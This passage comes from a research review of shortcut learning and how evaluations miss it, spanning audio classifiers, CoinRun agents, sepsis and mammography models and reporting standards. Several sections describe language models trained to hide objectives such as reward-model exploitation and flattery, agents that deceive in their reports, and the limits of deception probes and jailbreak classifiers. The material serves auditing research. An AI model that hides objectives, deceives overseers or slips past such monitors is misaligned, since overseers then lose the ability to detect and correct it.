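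To evaluate the method, the researchers trained classifiers on clips in which the target sound always came with a second sound, such as applause with laughter. They scored each classifier by averaging its detection rate with the share of clips without the target sound that it correctly rejected, so guessing gives 0.5. Both tests used the same clips without the target sound, so any drop in the score comes from the detection rate, which must have fallen by twice as much. The fifth column shows the fall calculated this way.

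| Target | Planted cue | Score with cue | Score without cue | Fall in detection rate | Cue the method named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | Female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 54 points | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 35 points | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car | Male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 26 points | "Male Speech" |
| Applause | Laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 15 points | "Laughter" |
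| Dog | Clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | none | none |

The held-in scores gave little sign of the worst fault. A liquid classifier trained without speech scored 0.829 on its own held-in test, slightly below the 0.847 scored by the classifier that depended on speech.

The dog classifier never learned to use the clock as a shortcut, although every dog clip in training had one. If the researchers hadn't checked this, they would have counted the missing clock concept as a failure of their method, when the method was right. They report success on four of the five models: the dog classifier and three whose shortcuts the method clearly named.

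This grading doesn't penalise false alarms, because an audio model passes if the target sound appears among its concepts, even if other concepts appear too. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the method also produced "Beep" and "Explosion". Bolaños and colleagues trace the beep to music that stops abruptly where a clip was cut. An auditor who didn't already know what the model had learned wrong would have to investigate both.

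### Finding and repairing faults with little data

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared repair methods under harsher conditions. The training sets were small, nearly all the images followed the planted cue, and the validation data used for choosing settings had the same imbalance. Many repair methods need to know which training images are conflict items. To avoid labelling each image by hand, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy, a tool that groups similar heat maps so that a person can label a whole group at once. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were complex or the conflict items very rare.

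Repairs based on explanations generally worked better than the others. The most consistent one adds edited copies of training images to break the link between cue and label. But the validation data contained too few conflict items to choose reliably between repaired models. This shortage, which lets a fault go unnoticed, also makes it hard to tell whether a repair has worked.

Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, map where in an image a model uses a shortcut and sort images by the pattern they find. They train a second model to predict the attribute suspected of being the shortcut, then compare its heat maps with those of the audited model. The method can therefore show where a shortcut appears only if someone already suspects it.

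### The coin at the end of the level

A system that takes actions can learn the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents (programs that learn to take actions that earn rewards) to play the video game CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

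This is called goal misgeneralisation because the agent's abilities carry over to the new levels but its goal does not. The levels with a moved coin are conflict items. The agent had practised on 100,000 different levels, but none of them varied the coin's position, the one feature that separates "get the coin" from "go right". A general lack of variety therefore wasn't the cause.

The share of coins collected is a misleading measure of this fault, because an agent that ignores coins still runs into many of them. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The difference is too large to be chance, but the agent probably did better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level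 it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues also varied how often the coin appeared in a random place during training. Randomising its position in 2% of levels greatly improved the goal the agent learned, and more randomisation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

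Agents needed more variety in a maze game, where Langosco and colleagues trained them to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner and then enlarged the area in which it could appear. The agents kept using the corner as a cue until that area was quite large, so a developer can't assume that 2% of exceptions, or any other fixed share, will be enough for a new task.

Finding out which wrong goal an agent has learned takes further tests. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just moving right. To check, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the agent's critic, the part that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. Someone who examined only the critic would have expected the agent to stop there.

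In another maze, researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line. When they then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. This is a fault only if its builders wanted it to seek the shape rather than the colour, and the training reward didn't distinguish between the two.

Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm that produced two candidate goals for CoinRun, and a person picked the right one from a pair of images. After further training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Their company owns the algorithm and they tested it on one game, so the result is weak evidence for their claim that the problem can be solved in general.

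### Audits of language models with hidden objectives

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective in a language model. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), one team trained the model to exploit known biases in a reward model (a program that scores answers during training) and not to reveal that it did so. Several other teams, who weren't told the objective, found it by relying heavily on samples of the training data. The one team without access to that data failed. With only one such team, we can't tell whether it failed for lack of access or lack of skill, but the result is a warning for outside auditors, who may get no training data.

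Automated auditors allow many more trials. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty, in copies of Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on example conversations that showed it and others on 40,000 invented documents describing evaluations in which the model had behaved that way. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models.

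The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which questioned each model and made ten guesses. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5% of audits succeeded. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. This tool has a helper model write many text fragments, which the audited model continues outside the chat format.

That average combines very different results for the two ways of planting behaviours. With the best tool, audits succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on the two groups of models trained on documents. Since all four groups were the same size, the success rate on models trained on conversations must have averaged about 31%. Both methods planted the same 14 behaviours, so the difference must come from the method. One likely reason is that a model trained on descriptions of its own fault tends to reproduce them when it continues a text.

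Extra tools didn't always help. An automated tester called Petri raised the number of successful audits, out of 64, from 17 to 41 for a habit of deferring to users, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for a behaviour related to animal welfare. Tools that read the model's internal activations helped somewhat on the document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, where success rose from 40.2% to 46.9%, but hardly at all on the equivalent models trained on conversations. Every model had a planted behaviour and the auditor was told to find it, so these figures don't show how often the auditor would report a fault in a sound model.

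*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) reports a smaller test in which researchers planted three objectives, including promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, in each of two models. They looked for internal features that a panel of reference models couldn't account for, and the feature for the planted objective ranked first in every run. But they ranked the features by comparing transcripts with and without the objective. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for wouldn't know which transcripts to compare.

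### Covering the lungs and the optic disc

When nobody planted the fault, researchers have no known fault to check their results against. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in ordinary medical datasets by covering the part of the image a doctor needs. For chest X-rays, they used 93,203 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection, and trained separate models on whole images, images without the lungs, and images with only the lungs.

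Models trained and tested on X-rays with a rectangle covering the whole lung area still reached an AUC of at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs) and 0.74 for pneumonia. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 and 0.60, so those facts alone don't explain the result. Models trained on whole images also did better when the researchers covered the lungs than when they covered everything else.

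Some real signs of disease may lie outside the covered area. To check, the researchers showed masked images to a radiology resident, who found only two of the 35 conditions present in images without the lungs. One was an enlarged heart, which was still visible. This is good evidence that PadChest contains cues doctors don't use and that models can learn them. It is weaker evidence about how much a model relies on those cues when given a whole image, because an X-ray reduced to a pair of lungs is unlike anything in the model's training data.

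The glaucoma models seemed to pass the same test. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, an eye disease, from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

| Images used for training and testing | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.68 |
| Disc only | 0.78 |
| Disc only, with a rectangular border | 0.64 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |

We would expect this pattern from a model that had learned the right thing, but the disc-only model was apparently using size as a cue. When Sourget and colleagues slightly enlarged the visible area in the glaucoma images only, the model's AUC rose to 1.0. The size of the disc alone isn't a sign of glaucoma. Doctors look at how much of the disc is taken up by its central hollow, the cup.

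That finding concerns a model trained on cut-out discs, where the outline is unusually prominent, so it doesn't show what the whole-image model uses. Heat maps also left this unclear, because they highlighted the disc, which is the right place, but couldn't show whether the model was measuring the disc or the cup. They were more useful for the chest X-rays, where they showed that a model used pacemakers as well as the heart itself to detect an enlarged heart.

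### Probes for deception

Some probes are designed to detect when a language model is misleading someone. A common way to build one is to give the model the same factual statements under two instructions, one to act as an honest person and one to act as a deceptive person, and train the probe to tell which instruction the model was given.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested a deception probe on ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers. Its AUC ranged from 0.374, worse than guessing, to 0.984. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so a developer who ran only that test would have thought the problem almost solved.

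The researchers then wrote instructions for particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. Choosing the best of the resulting probes for each dataset raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.797, but they chose after seeing the results. When they had to pick a single probe in advance, the average was 0.721.

They also found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and inferred that the probes detect an intention to deceive. That inference doesn't follow, because a probe can use any difference between the two instructions. The ordinary probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer about Boeing from a model that was playing a company spokesperson, perhaps because the role called for a lie.

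*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found a similar spread across four kinds of lie told by the same language model. The table gives AUCs for a standard probe at two depths in the network, and for a probe trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

| Lie | Standard probe, earlier layer | Standard probe, later layer | Same-dataset probe, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
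| Claiming a false identity when told to | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Giving a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of a dangerous task | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

At its default threshold, the later-layer probe caught 99% of the first kind of lie and none of the last kind. Moustafa and colleagues treat the table's last column as an upper bound on what a probe could achieve. But its scores are held-in, so those probes may have learned something specific to each dataset instead of a general sign of lying.

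A probe with a high AUC can also have a low detection rate at a usable threshold. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, and introduced pressures such as a broken file or a notice from someone in authority. A judge model compared each agent's report with what the agent had done. The researchers then replayed runs by Gemini models through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. The probe for false statements had an AUC of 0.979.

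| False-positive rate | Deceptive runs caught, of 37 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) |
| 5% | 37 (100%) |

The two results are compatible because AUC averages over every threshold. If six of the 295 runs without false statements outscored 30 of the 37 deceptive runs, the AUC would fall by only 6/295 × 30/37, or about 0.016. But a threshold strict enough to exclude those six would miss those 30 deceptive runs.

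With so few deceptive runs, the true detection rate at the strictest threshold could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 34%. The false-positive rate is per neutral turn, while the detection rate is per run, and runs averaged 16 turns. A developer would therefore still need to know what share of honest runs sets off an alarm.

The probe read the activations of a model processing another model's transcript, so it can't have picked up the deceiving model's intentions. It may have learned to detect when a report contradicts the record, which would be useful but would not help when the record is incomplete.

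### From planted faults to natural ones

Researchers plant faults in two ways, and the results carry over to ordinary models to different degrees. In CoinRun and the audio study, they arranged the training data so that two rules fitted it, and training determined which one the model learned. Natural shortcuts arise the same way, though the clock example shows that models don't always learn an available shortcut. In the hidden-objective audits, researchers trained the behaviour into the model directly. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that results from such audits can vary greatly with how the model was trained, and that it is unclear whether they carry over to behaviour that arises naturally.

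Models with planted faults also tend to rely more fully on the wrong cue than models with natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues kept only models that followed the cue at least 85% of the time, whereas the pacemaker model used both a shortcut and the heart. A method that finds the first kind of fault may miss the second. But natural faults could be easier to find in other ways, since nobody has trained most models to hide them. Success on planted faults therefore isn't a reliable upper limit on success with natural ones.

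Experiments with planted faults don't establish how common natural faults are or how often an audit would detect them. An auditor needs both numbers to interpret a clean result. Suppose one model in five has a serious fault and an audit never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds 58% of faults, the best average in AuditBench, a model that passes has about a 10% chance of being faulty. If it finds 31%, the chance is about 15%.

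## Evidence from systems in use

Some faults that nobody planted are found only once a system is in use. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-documented example. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and it contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, built the model to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Early treatment improves a patient's chances, so a useful model must detect sepsis that doctors haven't yet recognised.

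### A lower score at Michigan

Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays there and found an AUC of 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for almost one patient in five, and that only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would still have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

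The model also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The patients it flagged who had not received antibiotics in time made up only 7% of those with sepsis. Since the model flagged about a third of all patients with sepsis, roughly four in five of its correct alerts were for patients who got antibiotics in time.

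Singh traced the gap between the AUCs to how Epic built the model. Epic took its cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides defined onset differently.

In *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System*, Bennett, Russell and colleagues (2019) tested the model at five Colorado hospitals. Its AUC was 0.73, higher than the existing warning score's 0.62. But the model reached its alert threshold a median of seven hours after the first lactate test, a blood test that doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. The model didn't run in emergency departments, which may explain part of the delay.

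### Learning that doctors already suspect sepsis

The model's inputs include lab tests, medicines and procedures as well as vital signs. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics, and those orders enter the record used to calculate the model's score. Doctors are often right, so a model can reduce its training error by raising the score when such orders appear. Epic's definition of onset made this shortcut especially effective, because the label marked when a doctor acted.

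Suppose a doctor orders cultures at 9:00, the model's score crosses the alert threshold at 9:20, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 10:00. A test that counts every score before 10:00 records the alert as a 40-minute warning, although it came 20 minutes after the doctor ordered cultures.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of changing only which prediction scores counted in the evaluation. They used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered antibiotics, fluids, cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

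| Scores that count | AUC | Detection rate | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first of these orders, too | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the share of alerts that were correct is about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so picking patients at random would have been correct about as often.

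The shortcut explains only part of the drop, because records also contain less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without doctors' orders. Between the last two cutoffs, its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. Earlier, sparser data could account for more than half of the Epic model's drop, so the extra 0.06 is better evidence than the full drop that the model relied on the orders.

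Cutoffs for single orders are harder to interpret. The AUC was 0.53 using only scores from before blood cultures were ordered, and 0.61 using only scores from before fluids were ordered. Doctors ordered fluids for only 29% of patients with sepsis, so the fluids cutoff left most patients' scores unchanged, and the difference may not mean that the model relied more on cultures.

The finding that the sepsis model gave no useful early warning at Michigan holds however much of the drop in performance the shortcut caused. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), Tjandra says evaluators need to consider at what point in a clinician's work the prediction arrives.

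Testing at a new hospital doesn't expose this fault. Epic's training data included nothing from Michigan, yet the model scored 0.87 there over the whole stay, because doctors at Michigan also order cultures when they suspect sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the model. Kamran and colleagues got scores spanning that range at one hospital by changing the cutoff time for predictions. Epic could have run the same analysis before release if its development data recorded when doctors placed their orders. A rule requiring developers to report performance on predictions made before the first sign of clinical suspicion would have exposed the problem.

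### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can train it on their own patients. Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 visits to four health systems. The last column uses the threshold at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases at each system.

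| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before doctors acted | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at all four, and removing the scores that came after doctors acted lowered its AUC by no more than 0.03. This is good evidence that the new version relies much less on doctors' orders. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

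The high AUCs are partly due to the mix of patients. Kamran and colleagues studied only people admitted to hospital, while the newer study included emergency visits. Many of those emergency patients soon went home and were easy to rank as low risk. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found an AUC of 0.89 across all visits in a Massachusetts hospital group, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

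Dutta and colleagues ran the new version silently, so its scores couldn't influence treatment. Counting only scores before the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference under the consensus definition, as expected, because the team had already set the onset of sepsis at the culture or antibiotics. Counting only scores before the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, so the scores may still depend partly on doctors' suspicion. The mix of patients may also have changed, since a summary measure of how often alerts are right rose from 0.24 to 0.38.

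The label also depends on doctors. Under the consensus definition, as both studies applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert for a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would therefore count as a false alarm, although it would be especially valuable. The label can also come late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed descriptions of real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the official onset. A model could therefore raise an alert several hours before the official onset and still be slower than a good doctor.

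Epic told TechTarget that studies critical of its models had mostly tested the first generation. That is a fair defence of the new version, but Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one.

### A randomised trial of mammography

A randomised trial does not need a system's AUC to measure whether the system helps patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. Half had the usual screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, and helped them spot suspicious areas.

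| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial aimed to show that AI wouldn't raise their rate by more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher), so the trial met its aim but didn't establish that AI reduces the rate.

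The higher detection rate comes mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The published rates work out to about 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Many of the roughly 80 extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. The trial doesn't yet show how much the women gained from earlier diagnosis.

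The trial assigned women to each kind of screening at random, so it is much stronger evidence of benefit than a high AUC. But it compared two ways of running a screening programme and didn't examine what the AI responds to. A system that relies partly on some other cue common in these women's images could produce the same results as one that recognises tumours. Women screened under the same conditions would benefit equally from either system, but the difference matters when the scanners, patients or software change.

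### New scanners and new software

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found such a change in Google's mammography system. They first tested it on 115,973 British women screened in 2015 and 2016, then ran it silently at 12 London sites in 2023. After about two weeks, it was recommending further tests for 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

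The system's scores had shifted, but the AUC did not reveal this. It was 0.98 both in the older data and in 2023 because the system still ranked the images well. Equipment may be one reason for the shift. In the older data, the system recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer.

Even an image change that people can hardly see may affect an AI system's results. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an upgrade to image-processing software altered sharpness and roughly quadrupled an AI system's recalls. The paper's own audit of 498 British mammography machines found seven machine models, each with between two and seven software versions in use. A trial on a few of these combinations wouldn't establish how an AI system performs on the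 others.

The AI product also changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The share of cancers given the highest risk score rose from 87.1% to 93.5% among screen-detected cancers but stayed at about 45% among interval cancers. The update therefore improved results on cancers that radiologists were already finding, with no sign of progress on the ones they missed.

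A hospital can notice a jump in recalls within weeks, but counting missed cancers takes years. In the older data, Google's system detected 91.3% of cancers when Kelly and colleagues counted only those found at that screening. The figure fell to 54.1% with 39 months of follow-up, which added interval cancers and those found at the next screening. As with sepsis, an early count mainly measures how often the system agrees with what doctors have already recognised.

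### Counting missed attacks

Companies that run jailbreak classifiers can estimate false alarms in live traffic by reviewing a sample of blocked messages. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day, including ten attacks, and its classifier blocks nine of the attacks and 0.1% of the harmless messages. Reviewers would have about 1,009 blocked messages to check. The missed attack would be among nearly 999,000 messages that passed, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

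A missed cancer usually grows until it causes symptoms or shows up at a later screening, and a medical record then links it to the original mammogram. A missed jailbreak may leave no such trace, because the attacker has good reason to keep quiet and any harm may happen where the company can't see it. A biopsy can usually settle whether a lump is cancer, but reviewers may disagree about whether a roleplay prompt is an attack.

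Reviewing the messages that scored just below the alarm threshold takes less work than random sampling, but it finds only near misses. A classifier that has learned to recognise the form of familiar attacks may give a new kind of attack a very low score, so this review would miss it. The company can also send known attacks through the live system to measure how often it detects them, but the result may be poor evidence of how well it detects the attacks real attackers use.

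Another option is to run two detectors and estimate the total number of attacks from the overlap in what they catch, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population. If one detector catches 80 attacks, the other catches 50, and both catch 40 of the same attacks, the estimated total is 80 × 50/40, or 100. The calculation assumes that an attack caught by one detector is no more likely to be caught by the other. But two detectors trained on the same datasets may share a shortcut and miss the same attacks. If both missed another 100 attacks, the true total would be 200, but the estimate would still be 100.

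## What published studies report and what reporting standards require

Developers already had the data that would have exposed several of these faults, such as the different pneumonia rates at two hospitals or the annotators' word habits in SNLI. Outsiders can look for such faults only if developers publish enough about their data and tests, and surveys of published work suggest that developers often don't.

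### Surveys of published studies

A 2021 systematic review covered papers that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. The reviewers excluded 258 of the 320 relevant papers from the first nine months of 2020 because the methods were too poorly documented. They judged that 55 of the remaining 62 had a high risk of bias in at least one area, and that none of the models was ready for clinical use. Only 13 of the 62 papers reported a test on outside data, and one of those tests unintentionally used training images.

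Sixteen of the 62 papers took their comparison group from a pneumonia collection that contains only children aged one to five, and they commonly didn't mention this. A model trained on those children and on adults with COVID-19 can score well just by distinguishing children from adults. A table of ages for each source would have made the problem obvious, but of the 37 papers in the final group that used deep neural networks, 26 didn't report demographics for their training and test sets.

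In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) looked for a related problem, data leakage, across the sciences. Leakage is a spurious link between inputs and labels that comes from how researchers collected, sampled or processed their data. It raises test scores but doesn't hold in the population the researchers make claims about. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers from 17 fields that together documented leakage in 294 studies. They didn't sample studies systematically, so 294 is a lower bound and weak evidence of how common leakage is.

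Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of data leakage. One is duplicates shared between training and test data, which can inflate a score even if the model hasn't learned a shortcut. Another is the use of inputs the model shouldn't have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it, much as Epic's first sepsis model used doctors' orders. Kapoor and Narayanan put the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues under a third type, sampling bias in the test data.

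Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research that predicts civil wars. Of 124 papers, 12 fitted their criteria and came with complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only four that claimed complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. After the errors were corrected, the complex models had no substantial advantage. In one case, their lead in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. Kapoor and Narayanan could establish this only because the original researchers had shared their code and data.

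For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, 53.4% offered evidence that the benchmark measured it, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 53.4% figure is generous because it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate. When the team reviewed 46 of the papers twice, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

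### Construct validity

Bean and colleagues' survey concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Psychologists developed the idea in the 1950s for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measurement to Meaning* that validity depends on the claim as well as the test. By their reasoning, a flawed benchmark can still support a modest claim, such as a prediction of how well a model will do on more SNLI pairs, even if it can't support one about an abstract ability.

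*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic checks. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should separate that ability from others (discriminant validity).

Agreement between two tests can be very misleading when they share a shortcut. Suppose a model's standardised score on each of two NLI tests is 0.5C + 0.7A plus independent noise, where C is its skill at relating sentences and A is its use of annotation artifacts. C and A are independent, each with a variance of 1. The tests then appear to agree well, with a correlation of 0.5² + 0.7² = 0.74, but about two-thirds of that comes from the artifacts. SNLI and MultiNLI used the same method for writing hypotheses, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that either measures inference. A hypothesis-only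 baseline works as a discriminant check because it can't be making inferences, so a test of inference should give it a low score.

### What the standards require

Medical researchers have several reporting checklists. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that predict a diagnosis or an outcome, and has 27 items with 52 parts. Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Karandeep Singh, who worked on the pneumothorax and sepsis studies, helped write it. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) has 40 items.

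*Diagnostic accuracy of ovarian cancer using convolutional neural network* reports that CLAIM covers medical imaging, has 44 items, and has no scoring system for risk of bias. *Performance of Commercial Deep Learning-Based Radiation Dose Optimization Software in Pediatric Radiology* lists items in CLAIM's 2024 update on data sources, how authors divided the data, and the level at which they kept the parts separate (by patient or by image, for example).

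For science in general, Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" with 21 questions. Researchers who fill it in must argue that they kept training and test data apart, that every input is legitimate, and that the test data match the population they make claims about. REFORMS, a 2024 checklist by a larger group that includes both researchers, has 32 questions and also covers a study's goals, data quality and limits. Model cards, short documents that developers publish with a model, list its intended uses and its performance for different groups of people, such as those defined by age or gender.

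*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a frontier AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under these criteria, developers should state, for instance, which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. McCaslin and colleagues emphasise that the standard addresses the quality of the reporting, not of the tests.

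Legal duties apply mainly to a company's overall process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two such duties. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show compliance with the EU AI Act by signing its Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing those risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework, with fines of up to $1 million for violating it.

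Stelling and colleagues graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. These grades measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Companies tended to promise to develop safeguards without specifying them in advance, so such a framework needn't commit a company to any particular test of its jailbreak classifier.

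The table lists the rules that come closest to exposing a shortcut.

| Standard | What authors must report | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI, item 20b | Patient characteristics and number of cases "for each data source or setting", where applicable | Description |
| TRIPOD+AI, item 23b | Differences in performance between hospitals or countries, "if examined" | Test, optional |
| STARD-AI checklist, item 25 | Characteristics of the training, validation and test sets, "if applicable" | Description |
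| STARD-AI checklist, item 23 | Error analysis and assessments of bias, "if undertaken" | Test, optional |
| Kapoor and Narayanan's info sheet | Reasons why every input is legitimate | Argument |
| Bean and colleagues' checklist | Whether errors go along with confounders | Test |
| McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM | Results under "alternative testing conditions" | Test, left to the developer |

The medical reporting standards mostly require authors to describe their data. Requirements about tests that could reveal whether a model learned the wrong concept tend to apply only to authors who chose to run them. Under item 23b of TRIPOD+AI, researchers who compare a model's performance across hospitals must report the results, even if they are bad, while those who never compare hospitals have nothing to report. This gives researchers a slight incentive not to check. Item 23a requires results for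 "any key subgroups", and authors could count hospitals or patients with chest drains among these, but the only example given is sociodemographic groups.

### Applying the rules to three earlier cases

Item 20b would have required the researchers who trained the pneumonia model on pooled hospital data to publish the number of cases and patients at each hospital, which would have disclosed the cause of the fault. A reader could have used these numbers to calculate how well the hospital alone predicts the label. The researchers would not have had to do that calculation themselves or report the AUC within each hospital.

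Item 25 of the STARD-AI checklist would have been less useful because it divides the data by training, validation and test set. After a random split, each set would have contained about 10% pneumonia cases, so the table would have looked reassuring. Kapoor and Narayanan's info sheet might not have revealed the fault either. It lets researchers justify a whole group of inputs at once, so someone could defend the use of X-ray pixels in general, and that justification would cover the metal token in the corner as well as the lungs.

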